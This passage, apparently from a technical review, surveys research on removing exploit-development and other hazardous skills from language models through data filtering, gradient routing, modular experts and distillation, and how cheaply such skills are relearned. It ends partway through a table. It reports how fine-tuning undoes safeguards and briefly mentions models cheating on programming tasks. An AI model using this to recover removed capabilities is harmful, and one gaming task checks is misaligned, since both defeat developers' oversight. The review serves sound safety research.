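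Much of the corpus support came from closely related positions. Even when not in check, a player may not make a move that exposes the king to attack. Removing the targets at positions where such a move was possible cut the corpus support by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when the researchers removed random groups of positions. A developer could likewise strengthen a filter by removing material close to the unwanted skill. For exploit development, that material would include explanations of memory errors and crash reports, which people also need to repair software.

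### Why relearning gets cheaper as the deficit grows

To measure how quickly models relearned the skill, Marosi and Antal restored all the missing targets at different stages of training and counted the tokens a model then needed before it gave 60% of its probability to legal replies. The table shows this count as a percentage of the tokens a new model of the same size needs.

| Number of weights | Early return | Middle return | Late return |
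|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 24% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 24 million | 11% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 64 million | 11% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

At the late stage, the largest of these models needed about two training steps. The figures exclude 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the missing targets. Counting those steps, late returns in the chess models took 3.1–7.5%.

As general abilities improve, a model trained without examples of replying to check can fall further behind a fully trained model while becoming quicker to catch up. The fully trained model pulls ahead because it can use the improvement when it replies to check. The other model has nearly the same general abilities and needs few examples to learn to apply them to check. Training just one of the upper layers was enough, though this took two to seven times as many tokens.

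The fully trained model's lead also predicts how many tokens relearning takes. When a fully trained model at the same background loss would only just reach the required 60%, relearning took about 30% of the tokens needed to learn from scratch. When it would reach 80%, the fitted line for chess puts that share near 2%. Each further unit of log odds cut the share about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold for molecules.

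Among models that scored near the bottom, the untrained model's own score correctly ordered only 53% of pairs by how much data they needed to relearn the skill, little better than chance. The fully trained model's lead correctly ordered 85%. Two filtered models could therefore do equally badly on the same exploit development test, even though one might need far less data to acquire the skill.

Another possible explanation is that a well-trained network learns any new rule quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal scrambled the move labels in replies to check, using the same scrambling throughout. The scrambled rule was as hard as the true one for a new model to learn, but models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the true rule. In the smallest model, late in training, the scrambled rule took about a tenth of the tokens needed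 from scratch, and the true rule took less than a hundredth. So some of the saving comes from a general ability to learn new rules, but much of it depends on the rule fitting what the model already knows.

Relearning could also be quite narrow. A player can never block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. The researchers trained the smallest model on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. Its probability on legal moves rose from 57% to 90% on unseen knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on ordinary moves had the same effect on blocking. The same number of blocking examples raised the blocking figure to 89% but did not help with knight checks. Each result comes from a single training run. If exploitation techniques behave like this, relearning one would not bring back the others, though each might take little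 training to relearn.

### Never having a skill and losing it

The number of tokens a model needs to relearn a skill also shows whether filtering has an advantage over unlearning. Marosi and Antal made fully trained chess models lose the skill of replying to check, either by continuing training on data without such replies or by unlearning them with gradient ascent or a version of RMU. They compared these models with ones that had never trained on the skill, counting the tokens each needed to learn it from the point where both gave legal moves the same probability.

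Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the required level as models that had lost it. The gap was clearer when only 10% of the targets returned. Models that had lost the skill reached the required level in 51 of 52 cases, and in half of those they were already at that level when the targets returned. Models that had never trained on the skill reached it in 5 of 13 cases.

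After gradient ascent, ordinary training on other positions restored some of the lost skill without any examples of it, raising competence to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps. In models that had never trained on the skill, competence moved by less than 0.03. These models did not recompose the skill from general practice, so leaving the examples out kept the skill out better than gradient ascent did.

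The advantage of leaving the examples out varied with how thoroughly the other methods had removed the skill. For molecules, models without earlier training on the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as the others. For subject–verb agreement in English, where unlearning had left much of the skill in place, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many. The advantage also shrinks when the filter misses a few examples. Chess models trained with 3% of the target examples left in needed a quarter as much relearning as those trained with none.

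All these ratios compare small quantities. A model may need ten times as much data as an unlearned one and still need less than 1% of what a new model needs.

### Withholding a programming language

Marosi and Antal's largest test of document filtering is also the closest to software security. They cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 3.9 billion tokens of text. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. When they lifted the filter and continued training, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, and nine-tenths of the gap with 13%.

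The 2.1% excludes about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter let through. Counting these, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered one when half the gap closed. But leftover examples can't explain the same team's results with smaller models, which had 20 to 300 million weights and were trained on text with every document the team had labelled as astronomy, Rust or Chinese removed. In 11 of 12 cases, these models closed half the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the tokens on that subject that an unfiltered model had needed.

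The ability to write working Rust took longer to return than knowledge of its terms. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of the filtered model's answers compiled, meaning they could be translated into a runnable program, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. Half the gap in knowledge of terms had closed after 9.4 million tokens and three-quarters after 40 million, but the share of the filtered model's answers that compiled stayed between 16% and 20% until 126 million tokens. That share then rose to 29% at 252 million and 37% at 500 million, when 41% of the unfiltered model's answers compiled.

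An evaluator who tested only vocabulary would thus have overestimated how quickly the working skill came back. The delay may be longer for exploit development, which requires many more correct steps than a short function. However, even the unfiltered model produced a correct function less than 8% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about long technical tasks.

### Filtering medicine and biological threats

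Most other work on filtering withholds a broad field of knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They compared dropping whole medical documents with token filtering, which filters only the medical words and phrases within a document. One version of token filtering removes those words as prediction targets, as target thinning does, and the other also hides them from the model.

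With the medical words hidden (token filtering), the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, as one would expect if corpus support falls with progress. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no measurable effect on more distant subjects.

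That selectivity is encouraging for component abilities, but in a later study, performance on the closest subject still got worse. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training text of models with up to about 1 billion weights, then measured the models' error in predicting the correct answers to exam questions. The error for biology rose by roughly a quarter to a third as much as the error for medicine. The average error over general subjects hardly changed, so, as with RMU, an average over many subjects would have hidden the damage to biology.

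Medical ability also came back quickly. According to Marosi and Antal, Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones after training on medical text amounting to less than 0.2% of their pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, pretrained on some 20 billion tokens, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

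Filtering whole documents was only somewhat more durable than unlearning in these experiments. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing it took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the hiding of individual medical words took 13 times as many as RMU. Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to filtering: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Relearning then took about 2.1 million tokens, which is 20 times as many as after filtering alone but only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

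The strongest result for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, who targeted knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. Search each document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Keep the document if it contains fewer than two of them.
2. Pass the remaining documents to a classifier, a small model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. Remove those it judges to be about the target subject.

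The simplest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, 8.4% of the main training collection. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On the biology questions from WMDP, the models trained on filtered data scored at chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. They showed no apparent loss outside biology.

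O'Brien and colleagues next trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the withheld kind of text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning the knowledge throughout, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. The models could still use the withheld information when the prompt contained it.

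Differences in testing probably explain much of why this filter held for 305 million tokens when Glarou and Jaggi's failed after 100,000. A model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers from a small sample, which improves its predictions of them, but to answer questions about particular facts it needs material that contains those facts. In the Rust experiment, too, terms returned well before working programs did.

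A few hundred million tokens is also a small amount in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That argument is weaker for exploit development, because much writing about security is already public.

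### Does relearning really get cheaper in larger models?

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that read proteins as strings of letters. Filtering hurt the larger models more, in line with the other studies. But when the researchers put the viral proteins back, larger models needed more tokens to recover, which looks like the opposite of the trend in chess. Recovery was still cheap, at most about $80 for the largest model.

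The two studies set different targets. Marosi and Antal's chess models had to reach a fixed level, 60% on legal moves. Maiwald and colleagues' models had to match an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models perform better. Their larger filtered models learned faster per step but started further behind, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

For misuse, the fixed level is usually the more relevant measure, because an attacker needs a model that can do the job, regardless of how much better an unfiltered version would be. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that data filtering scales favourably, and the studies of medicine and proteins also find that the gap to an unfiltered model grows. But a dangerous level can still become easier to reach while that gap grows.

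Maiwald and colleagues also found that training on permitted data can restore some of the ability lost to filtering. They trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only measurements on non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still scored lower. Training a model to program better might similarly improve its exploit development, even if every security document is left out.

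### How close these skills are to exploit development

Filtering chess examples is easier than the filtering a developer would need to do, because a program can correctly label every move that responds to a check. Rust code is nearly as easy to label because its syntax is distinctive. Exploit development is harder to label because it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary bug reports and manuals. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, whereas a developer wants to remove text that improves a capability. The two overlap, but some passages that strongly improve a capability may not look dangerous.

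Check also requires only one decision at a time. Exploit development requires a long series of decisions, and small losses at each step multiply, so a filter could seem far more effective on a complete exploit than on any one step. The skill would still take little training to relearn, since a modest improvement at each step would bring most of it back. The chess models also had no chance to work through a position in words before moving, so the experiments can't show whether a model could deduce the rule and apply it.

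Medicine and biological threats also differ from exploit development because they consist largely of facts, most of which a model can't work out from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Exploit development requires some precise knowledge of special techniques, but it depends on general reasoning much more than a test of biological facts does.

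The true and scrambled chess rules may be the most useful comparison. Some of what an exploit developer knows resembles the true rule because it follows from how programs and processors work. General progress should make that part easier to relearn, as it did in chess. Other knowledge may be closer to the scrambled rule, with details that nobody could predict from ordinary programming, and filtering should keep that part out for longer. Anthropic attributes Claude Opus 5's security skill to general improvement, which gives some reason to think that the first part is large, but the model had also learned about security from ordinary web text.

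A direct test would need two capable programming models, one trained with security material and one without. Comparing their exploit development at equal programming ability would show how much the skill depends on that material. Training the second model on the withheld material would then show how much training it needs to acquire the skill. Ideally, this step would measure finished exploits as well as vocabulary, since finished work and vocabulary came back at such different speeds in Rust.

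## Can a model be trained so that the skill comes out cleanly?

Data filtering removes only the examples that somebody has found, and the chess models showed how much a few missed examples matter. Cutting a skill out of a finished network is difficult because training has already mixed the skill with everything else. Some designs try to avoid both problems by leaving the unwanted material in the training data but controlling which weights learn from it, so that a developer can delete those weights later. Another design trains a new network to copy an unlearned model.

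### Choosing which weights learn from an example

In ordinary training, every text can change all the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this. They multiply the gradients, which determine the changes, by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the text. Where the mask is 1, learning goes ahead as usual, and where it is 0, the text has no effect. To remove a capability from a language model, they use three steps:

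1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the network from scratch on all the text. On labelled examples of the unwanted capability, the new neurons learn normally, while the original parts of those layers learn slowly, not at all or in reverse.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

An invented example shows how a composite skill would be split between the new neurons (the module) and the rest of the network (the core). Suppose that perfect prediction of exploit tutorials scores 1, and that the core already scores 0.6 because it learned to program from ordinary text. A labelled tutorial then produces an error of 0.4. Only the module can learn from that tutorial, so it learns to contribute the missing 0.4. Deleting the module returns the score to 0.6 and leaves programming ability unchanged.

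The module in this example has learned only the skill-specific part, which is everything the core could not supply. Deleting the module therefore leaves the component abilities intact, and the model could still recompose the skill from them. Under the components-only hypothesis, the core would reach 1 by itself and the module would learn nothing. The order of training also matters. If the tutorials came before the core had learned to program, the module might learn some programming too, and deleting it would damage that general ability.

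### Examples that nobody labelled

Suppose a tutorial that the developer missed appears late in training. The core and the module together already score 1, so there is no error to correct and the core stays at 0.6. In a filtered model, which has no module, the same tutorial would push the core towards 1. A module that has specialised in a subject also takes up what the network learns from related, unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

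The researchers tested routing on a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total, and they varied how many of these stories were labelled. Whenever some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability to predict such stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. When all of them were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage routing had caused. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

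Absorption can also take in too much. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one of the numbers that the middle layers pass on. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, which they had not routed. With exploit development, absorbing unlabelled tutorials would help, but absorbing debugger manuals would do harm.

In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 terms such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine" to a small group of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the neurons at first raised the prediction error more on general text (by about 1.9) than on virology text (about 1.7). After the researchers briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and retrained it on two virology passages, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on virology text. The model had probably come to use those neurons for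 general text too, since nothing in the procedure prevented it.

### Switching the module off for harmless text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with selective gradient masking. The method reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer as the module and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | Module during prediction | Weights that learn |
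|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Module only |
| Labelled as harmless | Off | Core only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

The middle row protects component abilities the most. A developer could label debugger manuals and operating systems textbooks as harmless, and the core would then have to learn them without help from the module. Only a sample needs this label. In the experiments, 10% or 25% of the harmless text was labelled, and the rest of the harmless training text was left unlabelled.

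In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured leakage, the share of this unlabelled text that had in effect reached the core. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model ended up about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 of them, a leakage of less than 1%. By the same measure, a filter that missed those tokens would leak all of them. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

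Spanish is an easy case because nearly every Spanish word is recognisable as Spanish. The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain biology. It compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the three neighbouring subjects, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one.

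That is a good result for components, but the model needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance as a model trained normally. In the Spanish experiment, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's English was only about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after RMU. Masking's small lead over weak filtering may not mean much, because the later stages of relearning looked the same when Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one of equal general performance.

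### Modules for code and security

Both kinds of routing are designed for one unwanted subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives each of several subjects its own module, so that a developer can switch on different modules in the same model for different users. The researchers trained an 800-million-weight model on web text, papers and code, with extra modules for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Each module's subject made up 0.25% of the training text. Filtering would have needed five separate training runs to produce the same choice of models.

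When only half the text had labels, switching off a module removed much more of the subject than filtering did. With the modules switched off, the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% after filtering.

A figure of 60% also means that much of each subject remains. The same team's experiment with children's stories, this time fully labelled, suggests why. After the team removed stories about deadlines from the model, it still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 65%. A story about a deadline is mostly ordinary storytelling, which the core had learned from the other stories.

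Of the skills here, Lisp is the closest to a composite one. The core learned to program from other languages, so the Lisp module needed to hold only what Lisp adds. The cybersecurity module covers more than its name suggests. The researchers chose to train it on papers about security and cryptography, but also about networking and operating systems, which exploit developers draw on and many other people need to understand. Switching the module off therefore removes some of that knowledge too.

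For both modules, the researchers measured prediction error but did not ask the models to write Lisp programs or do security work. They accept that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. Cloud and colleagues similarly write that removing a capability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, and claim only that routing may reduce that harm.

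Routing can also work in post-training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it to stop models from cheating on programming tasks. However, cheating is an unwanted behaviour rather than a skill, and the models could still program.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

All the routing experiments that removed knowledge trained a model from scratch, which a developer with a finished model may not want to do. Many recent models seem to offer a shortcut because they already consist of separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If some experts handled only code, a developer could delete them.

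*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion weights and 128 selectable experts per layer. The researchers picked the 16 experts most associated with each of six subjects and switched off one group at a time. A group counted as separate if switching it off damaged its own subject at least three times as much as any other subject, and more than switching off 16 random experts did. Under the strictest test, only the Arabic group passed.

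Switching off the code group, the experts that process code, evidently did not stop the model from programming. It solved as many of 60 programming problems as before, though 60 problems are too few to rule out a small effect. The prediction error rose by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems, but also by 0.62 nats on maths problems. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script separates easily, while maths and code are harder to separate because they are computations that share machinery.

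REX, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore adds new experts to a finished model and moves the unwanted knowledge into them:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hacking text uses most, relative to general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the copies on hacking text only and the original experts on general text only, with the copies switched off for general text. Train the router to send hacking text to the copies.
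3. Delete the copies, and apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP cyber questions for three models with 26 to 35 billion weights. The last three rows show the scores after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58 | 59 | 51 |
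| New experts deleted | 43 | 45 | 48 |
| RMU alone | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| RMU alone, further training | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Full method, further training without the new experts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Full method, further training with the new experts, then deletion | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Deleting the new experts left most of the hacking knowledge in place, and most of the immediate removal came from RMU. After relocation, the router still gave the original experts more than half its weight on hacking text. The attention layers, which REX does not retrain at this stage, may also hold some of the knowledge. Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker routing to the new experts partly to the small amount of hacking text. But one would also expect this if hacking text relies heavily on abilities that ordinary technical text requires.

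The new experts matter more once training resumes. In the bottom row, the developer puts them back for the further training and then deletes them again, which removes most of what the model relearned about hacking. An outsider who downloads the public model can't do this, because that model doesn't include the experts. The row above is closer to the outsider's situation, and its scores rose to 36%. That is still better than RMU alone, but the training text was not about hacking, so an attacker who used hacking text would probably recover more.

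Jin and colleagues also show that relocation weakens performance on neighbouring subjects. When they removed biology from Intern-S2, RMU alone left the score on ten biology and health subjects at 86%, while the full method reduced it to 68%. On all other subjects, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The cyber version lowered MMLU scores by only one to two and a half points, but Gemma's score on school maths fell from 71% to 54% before further training brought it back to 70%. A loss like that would matter for exploit development, where the model should keep its reasoning ability. None of the main tests involved writing code or developing an exploit.

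### Copying a model that has unlearned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from the fact that a model can completely hide an ability it still has. They trained one model normally and another, the oracle, without any examples of the unwanted skill. Then they trained the normal model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. The normal model still relearned the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. But a new network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the oracle learned the skill about as slowly as the oracle did.

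The new network had no hidden remnant of the skill, because it had learned only from the oracle's outputs. Training an oracle takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce another's probabilities for the next token. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

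Their arithmetic experiment is among the closest tests of composite skills, since multiplication can be done by repeated addition and division by repeated subtraction. They generated a million problems, half addition and subtraction with numbers from 1 to 50, and half multiplication and division based on numbers from 1 to 20. Every division had a whole-number answer. Some problems were equations, such as "36 / 9 = 4", and others were word problems about marbles or cookies.

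The procedure had four stages:

1. Train a model with 300 million weights for 1,000 steps on all four operations mixed with English text, about 100 million tokens in total.
2. Make it unlearn multiplication and division. The best method took only ten steps. It trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on those problems, while practising addition and subtraction as normal.
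3. Distil the result into a student with random weights, for another 1,000 steps. The text again included all four operations, but the student learned to copy the teacher's useless predictions for multiplication and division.
4. Try to bring the skill back with 500 steps of training on multiplication and division, at ten different learning rates, and record the best score at each point.

The table gives the percentage of problems that the teacher solved before and after unlearning, for two of the three unlearning methods.

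| | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| After the even-probability method | 79.5 | 1.3 |
| After RMU | 61.5 | 6.8 |

The better method removed nearly all the direct skill at multiplication and division, but lowered addition and subtraction scores by eight points. RMU lowered them by 26 points and removed less of the skill. These unlearned models relearned the skill quickly. Students distilled from them relearned it much more slowly, some at nearly the same rate as a model that had never trained on multiplication or division. The student distilled from the RMU model did less well, so distillation can't make up for poor unlearning. Distillation also doesn't train the student to be better at addition than its teacher, so the student will probably have the same eight-point loss.

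### What distillation costs

A student with random weights has to learn everything again, which costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. If W is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α)W + αβN

α controls how much of the unlearned model is removed, and β sets the strength of the noise. The student starts from scratch when both are 1, and starts as the unlearned model when α is 0. Students with higher values of α relearned more slowly but required more training to repair. In arithmetic, the benefit was small until α reached at least 0.55. At 0.6, repair took about a fifth of the original training data. The strongest settings matched the durability of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. Repair stopped when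 the student reached 95% of its teacher's score on the retained skill. For addition and subtraction, that would be about 76%, compared with the original 87.5%.

The method did less well at removing hacking knowledge from an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. With α at 0.25 and no noise, relearning the WMDP questions became harder, but the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. With α at 0.6, MMLU fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues were limited to 300 million tokens for repairing the model, 0.015% of what Google had used to train it, and they expect a company with the original data to do better.

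Distillation trains a student model to imitate what the teacher still does. The student therefore learns the component abilities, as intended, but not a technique that never appears in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher still does exploit work that looks like ordinary debugging, the student will learn to do it too.

### Multiplying by adding

A student model that can't multiply directly might still find 7 × 8 by repeated addition. Lee and colleagues do not report testing for this. Their tests scored direct answers, so a score near zero shows only that the student can't multiply directly.

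A fair test would avoid the multiplication sign, because the student has learned to respond to it with useless predictions. It would also use only additions within the student's range, since the student practised adding only numbers up to 50. When 7 × 8 is worked out by repeated addition, the running total stays below 50 until the final answer, but for 19 × 20 it soon passes 50. Of the 400 possible products, 163 can be reached within the range. A tester could write these as chains of additions and give them to both the student and the model that had never trained on multiplication.

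Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret. These small models are trained mainly on short arithmetic problems and English text, so they may be unable to do seven additions in a row for any purpose. The test would be more informative on a model that can already work through long problems step by step and has lost only its direct knowledge of multiplication.

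## Can a model rebuild the skill by reasoning?

A model can rebuild a lost skill by chaining the abilities it retains into a procedure. For example, a model that can't multiply directly can find 7 × 8 by repeated addition. Reasoning can also restore lost knowledge. A model may deduce a missing fact from facts it still has, such as a person's age from their year of birth. It may also infer a rule from scattered evidence that never states it, as a newcomer learns which day a town's shops close by finding them shut. Researchers have mostly studied these three routes separately, using harmless stand-ins such as invented families and made-up functions.

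### Deducing a removed fact

Suppose a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the one it was supposed to forget. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define deep unlearning, a stricter goal that also requires blocking such deductions.

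Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". Ω(K ∖ U, R) is everything that follows from the remaining facts when one applies the rules as often as possible. A method deeply unlearns the target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

A minimal deep unlearning set achieves this without removing any fact unnecessarily. Suppose the model knows only the three facts above and that Wyatt's mother is Camila. Unlearning must then remove the target, the fact about his mother, and either the fact about his father or the one about Camila's husband. This gives two minimal sets of three facts each.

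Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model has kept. If a method removes only the target and the fact about Wyatt's mother, its recall is two-thirds, but the target still follows from the other two facts. The target can be deduced whenever recall is below 1, because any removal that blocks every deduction must include a whole minimal set.

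The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, along with 48 rules about families. They taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then tried to remove one relationship at a time using four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent could remove just the target relationship with little other damage. But blocking the deductions could require removing more than ten facts, and no method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from gradient ascent on a 7-billion-weight model, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 80%. That model lost about 160 of the 700 facts to forget one, and the target can still be deduced at 80% recall. Unlearning damaged knowledge of family relationships more than biographical facts, just as unlearning hacking damaged knowledge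 of computer security more than knowledge of distant subjects.

Wu and colleagues used their rules, not the models, to make the deductions. Their scores therefore show what a perfect reasoner could recover, and a real model might recover less. Other researchers question the model directly. *Breaking Chains* (2024) asks for the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive after the model has unlearned one of the two facts needed to answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also warns that indirect questions can recover a removed fact.

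*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods in this way and found that, in most models, answers to multi-step questions were easier to recover than answers to direct ones. The models may have deduced these answers, but the removed facts may also have still been in the weights. If unlearning blocks the usual way of asking for a fact, a roundabout question may still reach it without deduction. A model that had never learned the fact could serve as a control, since it would have to deduce the answer.

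*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping the facts that support the target, then removing as little as possible to block every way of deducing it. This might work for an isolated detail of an exploitation technique. But the supports for exploit development as a whole include its component abilities, which the developer wants to keep. The developer would also need a list of the possible deductions, and nobody has a set of rules that describes how exploits follow from general knowledge.

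### Inferring a rule from scattered evidence

Data filtering can fail in a similar way if the remaining documents contain clues to what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models can combine such clues during training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance between known cities and an unknown one called "City 50337". No single statement revealed that the city was Paris, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of Paris so the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour.

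They then asked the model questions unlike any in the fine-tuning data and allowed no written reasoning. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. When asked which food was common there, it gave the correct food a 57% probability on average, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The model had inferred where the city was and linked this to facts it had already learned.

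The researchers ran four other tasks:

- **Coins:** The models saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities that the models gave let the researchers tell the two kinds of coin apart in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
- **Functions:** The models saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as x + 14. They could then write a definition for most of the simple ones, but had trouble with more complicated formulas.
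- **Mixture of functions:** Each example came from one of two functions, and nothing in it named either function. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still did badly.
- **Parity:** The models had to work out hidden values of 0 or 1 from whether various sums were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences. That judgement is now over two years old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both, and later models may well do better still.

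A stronger reason to doubt that filtered exploit knowledge would come back this way is that GPT-3.5 already knew the possible answers. It knew about Paris and only had to use the distances to pick it out from other cities, and it knew what addition was when it had to find x + 14. By contrast, a model would have to invent an exploitation technique that was missing from its training data. The evidence was also unusually concentrated, with about 5,000 statements on each city, whereas hints about an exploitation technique would be spread thinly over an enormous amount of text. The chess models trained only on games without a check mostly failed to learn the rule for responding to one, which is further reason for doubt.

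### Chaining retained abilities into a procedure

A composite skill is most likely to return when the model chains its components, because the developer wants to keep those components. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied when a model that has the components can learn to chain them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the kinds of attempt that succeed become more likely. Critics had argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do.

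The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "balloon" gives "balon" and then "nolab". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, which prevented the model from guessing what they did. Training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked through single functions with their definitions in view. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so that it had to remember what each name meant.
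2. The model then practised with the definitions hidden. In reinforcement learning, its only feedback was whether the final string was right. It practised combinations from one group of functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations from another.

They compared reinforcement learning on pairs of functions with reinforcement learning on single functions and with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version of the model solved.

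| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
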